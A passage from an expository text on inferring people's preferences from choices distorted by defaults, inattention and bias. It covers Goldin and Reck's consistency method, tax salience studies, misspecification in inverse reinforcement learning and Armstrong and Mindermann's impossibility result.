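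The simpler form made another 20% of customers consistent. Only 5 of those 20 points were customers who prefer sharing, so 25% of the people it made consistent prefer sharing, less than half the figure among the original consistent choosers. In symbols, with a prime for the simpler form,

(*S*₀′ − *S*₀) / [(*S*₁ − *S*₀) − (*S*₁′ − *S*₀′)] = 0.05 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.25.

Only 5% of customers still follow the default, so the share of all customers who prefer sharing must be between 45% and 50%. On the ordinary form, a small majority of the consistent choosers had chosen to share. If the assumptions hold, the simpler form shows that most customers do not want to share.

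The estimate for the newly consistent can be very imprecise because it comes from small differences between four groups. With 1,000 customers in each group, the formula in Goldin and Reck's appendix gives a margin of about 17 percentage points on either side of the 25% estimate. The margin would have been larger if the simpler form had changed fewer people.

When many people remain inconsistent, the analyst has to extrapolate. She might try several levels of difficulty, see how preferences change as more people become consistent, and extend the pattern to the point where everyone is consistent. Or she might assume that attentiveness and preference follow a joint normal distribution and estimate the correlation between them. Either way, she has to assume that the people who stayed inconsistent fit the same pattern as those who became consistent.

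### A pension plan that changed its default

Goldin and Reck applied the method to data from Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance firm began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Before then, they had to sign up. Employees could still leave the plan, and Madrian and Shea report that its economic features stayed the same. The firm added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary. Automatic enrolment set the employee's own contribution at 3% of salary.

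Enrolment was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. So 49.1% of employees consistently enrolled and 14.1% consistently stayed out. Of the 63.2% who were consistent, 77.7% preferred to be in the plan.

The firm did not assign the defaults at random, so frame exogeneity depends on whether employees hired before and after the change were alike. Their observed characteristics were similar. Enrolment was higher under opt-out in every group that Goldin and Reck could distinguish by pay, age, sex and race, which is consistent with frame monotonicity. This is a weak test, however, because it would not have detected a few defiers in each group.

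Frame separability is more open to dispute. Madrian and Shea themselves thought that employees stuck with the default partly because they took it as investment advice. Goldin and Reck answer that if employees had taken it as advice, those who joined before the change might have moved their contributions towards the new default rate, but they did not. This is reasonable evidence, but new employees may look for guidance more than people who made the decision years ago.

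The estimates for all employees depend on what else the analyst assumes.

| Assumptions | Inconsistent employees who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| The four assumptions without frame monotonicity | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four assumptions | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, and consistency unrelated to preference | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| All four, and consistent employees at least as likely to prefer enrolment | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
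| All four, and matching on pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four, and a model in which people act when enough is at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The model in the last row assumes that everyone in a demographic group finds it equally hard to leave the default, and that the benefit of enrolment is normally distributed. Differences in consistency within a group then come entirely from differences in how much people gain or lose by enrolling. Matching should do worst in this situation, yet the estimate for all employees falls by only about six points.

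The difference is larger and matters more for the employees whom the default affects. Under matching, a clear majority of them appear to be better off enrolled. The stakes model's estimate is 56.1%, with a standard error of 4.7 points, so a minority is also plausible. An employer who wanted to follow the majority of these employees would have good support for automatic enrolment under the matching assumptions, but rather weak support under those of the stakes model.

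### Evidence that consistency and preference go together

Goldin and Reck looked for a connection between the two figures by estimating both for each demographic group. Groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred enrolment. On the best-fit line, each 10-point increase in the share who were consistent goes with an increase of about 8 points in the share who preferred enrolment.

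Pay accounts for much of the connection between choosing consistently and preferring enrolment. With age, race and sex held constant, employees earning more than $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning less than $20,000, and among consistent choosers, the higher earners were 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. In every group of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent choosers preferred not to enrol.

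This is strong evidence against treating the consistent employees as typical of the whole firm, but weaker evidence about the inconsistent employees within any one group, because their preferences cannot be observed in the data. In principle, the preferences of consistent and inconsistent employees with the same pay and age could differ in the opposite direction and cancel out the pattern between groups, though Goldin and Reck think this unlikely.

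Young and low-paid employees may have a sensible reason not to enrol. Employees who left within two years lost the firm's contributions, so those who expected to leave early had less to gain from enrolling. Groups with more people still at the firm after two years were also more likely to prefer enrolment, and the fitted line explains over 90% of the variation between groups. This suggests that the estimates reflect real differences in what employees stood to gain. However, groups that change jobs often might also be more impatient, which would produce a similar pattern.

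Wanting to be enrolled in a retirement plan also does not necessarily mean wanting to save more overall. *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* (Reuter, 2024) reports that automatic enrolment raises savings less in the long run than in the short run, and that people finance some of the extra saving with debt.

### When every frame carries the same bias

Like the unambiguous choice relation, this method cannot detect a mistake that a person makes every time, because the consistency principle then fails. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with present bias. People choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and the experimenter randomly makes one of them the default. Some people accept the default, and the rest choose actively but with present bias.

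Suppose the choice is between $80 now and $100 in a year. An active chooser has an annual discount factor of *δ* = 0.95 and multiplies the value of anything later by a further *β* = 0.7. She values the $100 at 0.7 × 0.95 × $100, or $66.50, so she takes the $80. Because she does this whichever payment is the default, the method counts her as a consistent chooser who prefers the $80. If the analyst thinks that *β* is a bias and that *δ* alone expresses her preference, the later payment is worth $95 to her and she has chosen wrongly under both defaults. Removing the effect of the default leaves the effect of present bias in place.

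In this case the experimenter could also offer some people the same two payments, but with both in the future. She could use the method to remove the default effect from each version of the choice, and then compare the results to estimate *β* and *δ*. But she has to suspect present bias before she can design this comparison. She also has to decide, as with Norma's lunch, whether it is a bias at all.

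The same worry applies to the pension plan. Employees who stayed out under both defaults may have been sensibly avoiding contributions they would forfeit, or may have wanted cash now and regretted it later. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a 2001 survey in which 68% of employees at a large American employer felt that they were saving too little. This makes a shared bias towards the present plausible, though it does not prove that they were saving too little.

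Present bias makes the method fail only if the bias affects what people choose when they act, and not just how long they delay. Suppose an employee puts off the paperwork because she would always rather do it tomorrow, but chooses well once she does it. Her bias keeps her at the default for longer, but if she ever goes against it, her choice still matches her preference.

### Later tests and applications

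An experiment with a neutral frame can test the extrapolation from consistent choosers to everyone else. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) uses a study by Serra-Garcia and Szech of about 600 people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Some participants had an appointment by default, some had no appointment by default, and the rest had to choose without a default. The share who chose to remain unvaccinated was 34.2% when participants had to opt in, 30.3% when they had to opt out, and 33.5% with no default.

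If the consistent choosers were typical, the share without a default should have been 0.303/(0.303 + 0.658), or 31.5%. Averaging the shares under the two defaults gives 32.3%. Benkert and colleagues got closer to the actual share, at 33.8%, by using the time people took to answer. They assume that people answer more slowly the nearer they are to indifference, and that the two defaults shift an indifferent person by equal amounts in opposite directions. The people whom one default pushed into refusing the vaccine should then be among the slower refusers, and the analyst can estimate how many there were.

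On these figures, about 82% of the participants whom the default affected preferred to remain unvaccinated, compared with 31.5% of the consistent ones. That gap would indicate strong selection, but with about 200 people under each frame, each rate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, and the rates under the two defaults differ by only 3.9 points. When Benkert and colleagues repeatedly resampled the two default groups, their method came closest to the neutral result in 57% of the draws and the estimate from consistent choosers did in 23%. They held the neutral result fixed, so these percentages don't account for its sampling error. The comparison also tests only the simple extrapolation, without the matching that Goldin and Reck recommend.

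An analyst can learn a lot when many people go against the default. *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, by Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, studies a German reform that automatically enrolled low-income employees in the public pension system. The reform raised participation by 23 percentage points, but most employees opted out. If the four assumptions hold, everyone who opted out is a consistent chooser who prefers to stay out, so most of the employees prefer to stay out, whatever the others want.

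The default had a stronger effect where the incentive to enrol was higher. This can happen even if people pay more attention when more is at stake. If most people would rather stay out, a larger incentive to join brings many of them closer to indifference, and so makes them less likely to act. The effect was also stronger among people who did not know whether they were enrolled. Because they were unaware of their status, their failure to change it is little evidence of what they prefer.

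Consistency also depends on which frames the analyst compares. In *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, De Bresser and Knoef (2025) asked people in the Netherlands to keep their pension contributions unchanged, or to suspend or double them for one, three or five years. One default was a three-year suspension and another was a three-year doubling. Each raised the share of people choosing that option by 22 percentage points, but their influence differed across groups. The suspension default had the most influence on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default influenced patient people, people who do not procrastinate and, especially, impulsive people.

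An analyst therefore cannot label people once as following defaults or not, and then reuse those labels for another default. With more than two options, the analyst also needs to know what each person would have done otherwise. Someone who accepts a three-year suspension of contributions saves less if they would have kept contributing, but more if they would have suspended contributions for five years.

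## Modelling the distortion and correcting for it

Goldin and Reck's method relies on people whom a default does not move. An analyst who knows how the default works can also learn something from people it may have moved. She writes down how likely each choice would be under each preference the person might have. She also needs a *prior*, which is her view of how likely each preference was before she saw any choices. Bayes' rule combines the two:

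P(preference | choice) ∝ P(choice | preference) × P(preference).

The sign ∝ means that she calculates the right-hand side for each possible preference, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. P(choice | preference) contains her account of the distortion, so the correction can be no better than that account.

### Random slips and steady pulls

The standard account allows only for noise. If option *a* has utility *u*(*a*), the probability that a person chooses it is

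P(*a*) = *e*^(*αu*(*a*)) / Σ *e*^(*αu*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every option *b* on the menu. The number *α* measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At *α* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *α* grows her choices approach perfection. If one of two options is worth a point more than the other, she picks it 73% of the time when *α* is 1 and 95% of the time when *α* is 3.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately. Economists usually attribute the randomness to things the chooser knows and the analyst doesn't, while machine-learning researchers more often treat it as error. A driver who takes the slow road may have made a mistake, or may have wanted to pass her mother's house. The formula has been useful in practice, whichever explanation is right.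 Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

However, the formula implies that people choose the better of two options at least half the time, whatever the value of *α*, so it cannot describe a steady pull towards the worse one. Suppose B is worth one point more than A to a customer, and *α* is 1, so she picks B 73% of the time when she thinks about the choice. If A is the default and she thinks about the choice only half the time, she ends up with B in 37% of cases. The formula can fit that figure only if A is worth 0.55 points more than B, which is the reverse of her actual preference.

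### A default that some people never notice

The remedy is to put the pull into the model. Suppose a person keeps default A with probability one half whatever she prefers, and otherwise picks the option she prefers. Before seeing her choose, the analyst gives even odds to her preferring A or B. If she prefers A, she is certain to end up with it. If she prefers B, she ends up with A half the time. So after she chooses A, the probability that she prefers it is

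(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

Her choice of A is some evidence that she prefers A, but much weaker evidence than ordinary revealed preference would suggest. If she had chosen B, we could conclude that she prefers B, because in this model only people who prefer B choose it.

Suppose the analyst then watches her choose A ten more times. How much the analyst learns depends on whether passivity is permanent. If some people are always passive and the others always attentive, the extra choices add nothing, because a passive person keeps A whatever she prefers and an attentive person repeats her first choice. But if everyone is passive on some occasions and attentive on others, at random, a person who prefers B has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of keeping A eleven times in a row. The table shows the probability that she prefers A, including for an analyst who considers the two accounts of passivity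 equally likely.

| Observed choices | Passivity is permanent | Passivity is drawn afresh each time | Even odds on the two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| A eleven times | 67% | 99.95% | 80% |
| B at any point | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Outside the laboratory it is often hard to tell why someone repeats a choice. *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* points out that sticking with a good option saves effort, but that people may also stick with one that has become worse than the alternatives.

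If passivity is permanent, the analyst learns more by changing the default to B than by waiting. A person who still chooses A must prefer it. A person who now ends up with B must be passive, so her choices don't show which option she prefers, and the odds that she prefers A return to even.

The model can also allow for mistakes. If attentive people pick the wrong option one time in twenty, a single choice of B makes a preference for B 95% likely rather than certain.

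### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied the same method to more complex distortions. Their model allows for random noise, false beliefs, and plans that people make and then abandon. It represents the abandoned plans with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first counts for $3.44 and the second for $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

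Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee such reversals from people who don't. Their example is a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there. If she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Her walk makes sense if she preferred the café from a distance and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

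The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculates how likely the observed walk would be under each. From Alice's walk it infers either that she chooses very erratically or that she failed to foresee the temptation. In the latter case, she must value the café more than the donut, since she headed there, but not by enough to resist the donut. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth's detour may also mean that she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The program keeps both explanations of her detour open.

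To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. These people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the two walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations the same way.

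A final experiment tested whether people infer preferences from more than how often someone chooses each option. Fifty people saw someone go to the donut chain twice and take Beth's detour to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 people (54%) agreed, which is too close to an even split to establish a majority view. The responses still differ from the prediction of a noise-only model, which would infer a preference for donuts because the walker chose them more often.

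Agreement with human judges shows that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but both could be wrong, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard. The model also treats the walker's undiscounted ranking as her real preference, which is as open to dispute as trusting Norma's morning choice of salad.

Another way to handle temptation is to observe choices between menus as well as choices of items. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies people who first choose a menu and later choose an item from it, possibly under temptation. Their menu choices can reveal what they wanted before the temptation arose, which their item choices alone do not. Someone who expects to give in may prefer a menu with only salad to one with salad and pizza, while someone who never felt tempted would have no reason to want the smaller menu. Milli gives a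 procedure for recovering a person's rankings of menus from such comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs grows a little faster than the square of the number of items, or a little faster than the number of items if an approximate answer is enough. The procedure assumes that people foresee their temptations as Beth does, whereas Alice would see no point in the smaller menu.

These models also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the analyst watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead considers people who are still learning what to do, whose early choices may be worse evidence than their later ones.

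### Using a better-informed choice as the benchmark

Economists often look for a situation in which the distortion is absent, treat choices made there as correct, and measure how far other choices depart from them. This lets them avoid modelling the chooser's thoughts. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, did this with sales tax, which most American shops leave off the price tag and add at the till. For three weeks in 2006, they gave about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket an extra tag showing the price with the 7.375% tax included. Sales of these products fell by about 8% compared with similar products in the same aisle and in two other shops.

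Most shoppers learned nothing new about the tax rules from the tags. In a survey, the typical shopper knew for seven out of eight products whether they were taxable. Apparently shoppers knew about the tax but did not think about it while shopping. To estimate how much of it they ignored, Chetty and colleagues divide the fall in sales by the fall that a price rise as large as the tax would cause. For these products, a 1% price rise reduces sales by between 1% and 1.5%. If the figure is 1.5%, a 7.375% rise would reduce sales by about 11%, so shoppers had been ignoring roughly three-quarters of the tax. If it is 1%, they had been ignoring all of it.

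Hundreds of new tags might have put people off for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. Increases in excise tax, which is included in the displayed price, reduced beer consumption about ten times as much as similar increases in sales tax.

To infer welfare from these results, they assume that taxes affect people only through what they end up buying, and that people choose correctly when they can see the full price. Suppose a shopper would pay at most $10.30 for a face cream that costs $10 before tax and $10.74 after. She buys it when the label leaves out the tax but not when the label includes it. If her choice when she sees the full price is correct, the cream costs her 44 cents more than it is worth to her. By the same reasoning, a tax can do harm even if sales of the taxed product don't change, because a shopper who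 overspends without noticing has less left for other things.

Chetty and colleagues present this as an application of Bernheim and Rangel's approach, treating choices made when the tax is not visible as suspect. This assumption is easy to accept, since hardly anyone would defend forgetting the tax.

Information can play the same role as the tags. Suppose a shopper would pay $2 extra for an energy-saving light bulb, but $5 extra once she has read how much electricity it saves. The bulb costs $3 more than an ordinary one, so without the information she buys the ordinary bulb. If her informed choice is the benchmark, she loses $2 by doing so. A subsidy of a little over $1 would correct her choice. Banning the ordinary bulb would also correct it, but would cost another shopper $2 if he dislikes the light and would pay only $1 extra even after reading the same information. This case is more open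 to dispute than the tax, because a leaflet about electricity may lead people to think too much about running costs and too little about the colour of the light. The "informed" choice would then also be affected by framing.

The average mistake can also hide important differences between people. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones ran an online shopping experiment with 2,998 people for *Attention Variation and Welfare*, which also shows in theory that a tax does more harm when some people overlook it more than others do. Suppose a product costs $10 plus $1 tax, and is worth $10.80 to Ann and $10.20 to Ben. If both notice half the tax, the price seems to be $10.50, so only Ann buys it. If Ann notices all of the tax and Ben notices none, the price seems to be $11 to her and $10 to him, so only Ben buys it. Sales and average attention are the same in both cases, but in the second the product goes to the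 person who values it less.

### Separating value from a boost, and from attention

When no choice is clearly free of distortion, the analyst can model the distortion mathematically and estimate it. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* does this for products that a shop recommends or labels as best-sellers. A product has utility *u* without the recommendation or label and *u* + *v* with it, where *v* is never negative. In the simplest version, each product's market share is its utility divided by the total utility of all products.

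Suppose a pair of headphones has 20% of sales when no product carries a label, and 50% when it alone carries one. If we set the total unlabelled utility to 1, then *u* is 0.2. The boost *v* satisfies (0.2 + *v*)/(1 + *v*) = 0.5, so *v* is 0.6, three times the headphones' unlabelled utility. To estimate *u* and *v* for each of three products, an analyst needs only four sets of market shares, one with no labels and one with each product labelled in turn.

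The general version of the model is also testable, because some patterns of sales would contradict it. Suppose product *a* has 70% of sales without labels, 45% when only *b* or only *c* has a label, and 10% when both do. The model rules this out, even though it looks like ordinary competition. Each label alone draws away 25% of customers. Anyone who leaves *a* for *b* when both have labels would also leave when only *b* has one, and the same goes for *c*. So the two labels together can draw away at most 50%, and *a* should keep at least 20%.

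Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, shows how much can depend on the form an analyst picks. Suppose everyone buys a product when it is free, nobody buys it at $3, and sales fall steadily in between. When the price rises from $1 to $2, the share of people who buy it falls from two-thirds to one-third. There are two ways to explain this:

- People value the product differently, at anything from nothing to $3. Those who stop buying valued it at between $1 and $2, so the price rise costs each of them less than $1.
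- Everyone values the product at $3 or more, but each person stops considering it above some price of her own. Those who stop buying were gaining at least $2 from it, and they lose all of that.

The average loss across the population is 50 cents on the first explanation and at least $1 on the second. Patel proves that the attention model can reproduce any sales data that the usual model of differing tastes can produce, provided income does not affect the choice. An analyst therefore cannot determine which loss is right from sales figures alone. Patel acknowledges that assessing one person's loss partly from other people's choices is a drawback of the attention model. Where possible, he would check the results by observing the same person under different conditions in an experiment.

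### When the model of the chooser is wrong

In the default example, our estimate of how many people prefer A depends on the passivity rate *q*. Suppose 90% of a large population choose default A. This group is everyone who prefers A plus a fraction *q* of those who prefer B, so the share who prefer A is (0.9 − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

| Assumed passivity rate | Implied share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
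| 75% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 85% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% |

Every row fits the data perfectly. If the true rate is 80%, people are evenly divided, but an analyst who assumes 75% will report a clear majority for A, and one who assumes 85% will report a large majority for B. An analyst cannot, in general, determine the right rate from behaviour alone.

The same error makes an analyst overconfident about individuals. If she assumes that people are passive half the time, when in fact they are passive nine times in ten, she will be convinced that someone who chooses A eleven times prefers it. With the correct rate, the probability that the person prefers A is only 76%.

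This problem also arises, on a larger scale, in inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can differ from the standard models before the inference fails. If people choose by the noisy-choice formula and the analyst has unlimited data, a wrong value of *α* is harmless, because it rescales all the utilities without changing their order.

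Other mistakes are much more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) score the distance between two reward functions from 0 (identical rankings of all ways of behaving) to 1 (opposite rankings). An analyst who is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor, or about how actions lead to outcomes, cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, the distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

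Small errors can matter so much because some rewards cancel out at one discount factor but not another. Suppose a person gets 990 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If she multiplies the next step's rewards by 0.99, the pair is worth 990 − 990 = 0 to her, so a program that assumes 0.99 can't be used to determine whether her reward function includes the pair. But if her real factor is 0.98, the pair is worth 10 points every time she visits the room, and larger pairs in the same ratio would be worth more.

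These theorems show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are. An analyst could rule out strange rewards like the one in the example, provided she doesn't also rule out the true ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic for a similar reason. They also prove that a tiny difference between a person's behaviour and the analyst's model can produce a very large error, but their proof needs a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the analyst happens to observe. Under milder conditions, the expected squared error is at most proportional to the gap between the model and the person, so a better model tightens the limit on this error. The main condition is roughly that an option never becomes less attractive as its reward rises. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla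 should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of an accident, and with ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and the program had to infer where the pad was from how they flew. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect flying to something closer to how people actually flew. This is encouraging, but the program had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' own behaviour. An analyst outside the laboratory would not know which way to adjust the model. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely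 true in practice.

A noise-only model can lead to badly wrong inferences about what people value when their choices are biased. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who looks only a few steps ahead and so walks to a small nearby reward, never noticing a larger one further off. A program that treats her as noisily rational infers that she values the two rewards about equally. In the paper's simulations, modelling a bias incorrectly harmed the inference far more than the bias itself did.

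An analyst who can't model the bias can at least avoid trusting the choices too much. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting *α* too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose B is worth a point more than A, but the person picks A. An analyst who starts with even odds on B being a point better or a point worse will still give the truth a 27% chance if she assumes *α* is 1, but less than 1% if she assumes it is 5. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong *α* is harmless, because Ghosal and colleagues' program learned from only a handful of choices, so a few slips could badly skew its estimates.

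An analyst can also vary *α* from one choice to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for adjusting it to each response, because distrusting every response to a tricky question also discounts the responses of people who weren't misled. In the default example, this would mean giving little weight to a choice of A and full weight to a choice of B.

Ghosal and colleagues estimate *α* by first giving people a known goal, so that any departure from it must be an error. They found that this improved the later inferences even when people had systematic biases that the formula doesn't describe. An analyst could measure passivity in a similar way, by paying people to end up with B, making A the default and counting how many keep A. But she would have to assume that the rate of passivity is the same in the experiment as in pension choices, and people may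 be more or less attentive to a small payment than to their own pension.

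## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

When 90% of people keep a default, many combinations of passivity and preference fit the figure equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even with far more behaviour, a program that learns the preferences and the distortion together cannot choose between these combinations without assumptions that the behaviour does not supply.

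### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things. Her reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. Her *planner* *p* is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including all her skill, errors and biases. Her policy *π* is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

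*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Their first theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce *π* regardless of the reward function.

Suppose a woman chooses between A and B, and always keeps whichever is the default. At least five pairs explain this.

| Explanation | Planner | Rewards when A is the default | Rewards when B is the default |
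|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Picks the highest reward | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| Indifferent | Keeps the default, whatever the rewards | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Perfectly perverse | Picks the lowest reward | A: −1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −1 |
| Passive, prefers A | Keeps the default, whatever the rewards | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| Passive, prefers B | Keeps the default, whatever the rewards | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 1 |

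The rational woman accepts defaults because she wants to, while the perverse woman accepts them because she always does what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann call these two explanations degenerate, along with the one in which the woman is indifferent. Most people would consider only the two in which she is passive.

A program that tried to help her by maximizing her rewards would act differently under each explanation. It would leave her with the default if she is rational and always move her off it if she is perverse. Under one passive explanation it would always give her A, and under the other it would always give her B.

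A helper who knows nothing about a person's planner can't protect her from a serious mistake. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and he must give her either A or B. If he picks one and is wrong, she may lose 2 points. If he tosses a coin, her expected loss is at most 1 point, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a general theorem showing that, whatever a helper does, the loss is at least half the worst possible for some reward function.

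### Why more observations do not help

Under all five explanations, the woman is certain to keep the default, so each observation of her keeping it multiplies their probabilities by the same number. If an analyst starts out thinking that she is three times as likely to be passive and prefer A as to be passive and prefer B, the odds are still three to one after a thousand observations.

The analyst could try a new situation, such as a form with no default. Suppose the woman picks A. Her choice is good evidence that she prefers A only if people choose what they prefer when there is no default. Under the rational explanation, A can have a reward of 1 in the new situation, and under the perverse explanation it can have a reward of −1. The indifferent planner can pick A there for no reason. The woman may also prefer B and choose badly when she has no default to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann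 assume the analyst knows the whole policy from the start, which already includes the result of every such test.

In a similar example from Armstrong, an agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which the agent presses a different button. The switch might override what the agent wants, as coercive brain surgery would. It might instead free the agent from an annoying social obligation, or it might change what the agent enjoys. All three accounts are consistent with the agent's complete program.

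Scientists often have rival theories that predict the same observations. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute it, but this is harmless, because an engineer would build the same bridge using either theory. Two accounts of a person's wants can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI system that served one set of wants would act very differently from one that served the other. A reader of the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Drinking coffee may be a mistake caused by dependence, or avoiding heroin may be the mistake, since people who try it behave as if they want more.

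### The ambiguity that more environments can remove

Researchers knew before 2017 that inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer, but that problem is milder than separating values from errors. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into two parts. The first concerns only the units of reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so the analyst doesn't need to tell them apart. The second is that someone's behaviour in a single environment may not show which of two different things they want. If a man walks to a street with a café and a bookshop, he might be going to either.

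In the second case the analyst can watch him somewhere else. If the bookshop moves across town and he still walks to the same street, he was probably going to the café. Amin and Singh prove that an analyst who can design the environments freely needs only a few of them to recover everything about the rewards except their units, as long as the person isn't indifferent to everything. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two suitably different environments are typically enough when people choose with a known kind of randomness.

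These results all take the planner as given. Amin and Singh assume that the man always acts to maximise his rewards. If he might instead be acting to minimise them, his second walk could equally show that the café is the place he most wants to avoid, and observing him in a third environment would not settle which.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The perverse woman seems absurdly contrived, and scientists normally reject contrived theories in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The argument has three steps:

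1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour. A short extra program can apply one to the other, which gives her policy.
2. Another short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the rational explanation, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. For the indifferent explanation, it builds a planner that follows the policy whatever the rewards.
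3. The degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most the length of these short programs.

If *K* is complexity and *c* is the combined length of the extra programs, then

*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(simplest pair) + *c*.

A similar trick reverses the values in any explanation, including the correct one. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat that function's negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*, so behaviour alone cannot show whether someone wants what *R* describes or the exact opposite.

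The proof assumes that the programming language can express these conversions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long, but only if they already knew the correct explanation. The size of *c* also matters, because a standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so even 10 extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, complained that the submitted version put no upper limit on its constant. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's argument, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he still takes it as a sign that the usual machine-learning methods of favouring simple models would fail too.

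Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a reasonable explanation has to include how strong every bias is and why, for example, arbitrary numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and individuals change their minds about it. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from errors.

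These are good reasons to think that the reasonable explanation is long, but weaker reasons to think that it is longer than its rivals, because any explanation of a person's whole behaviour must be long. The shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may do so using something like her real wants and errors. Even then, the degenerate explanations would be at most *c* bits longer, and the reversed explanation would be about as short as the real one.

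Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate explanations remain competitive when a program's running time counts as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but someone could then combine them, for instance by treating the woman as indifferent on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends.

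### What the result leaves open

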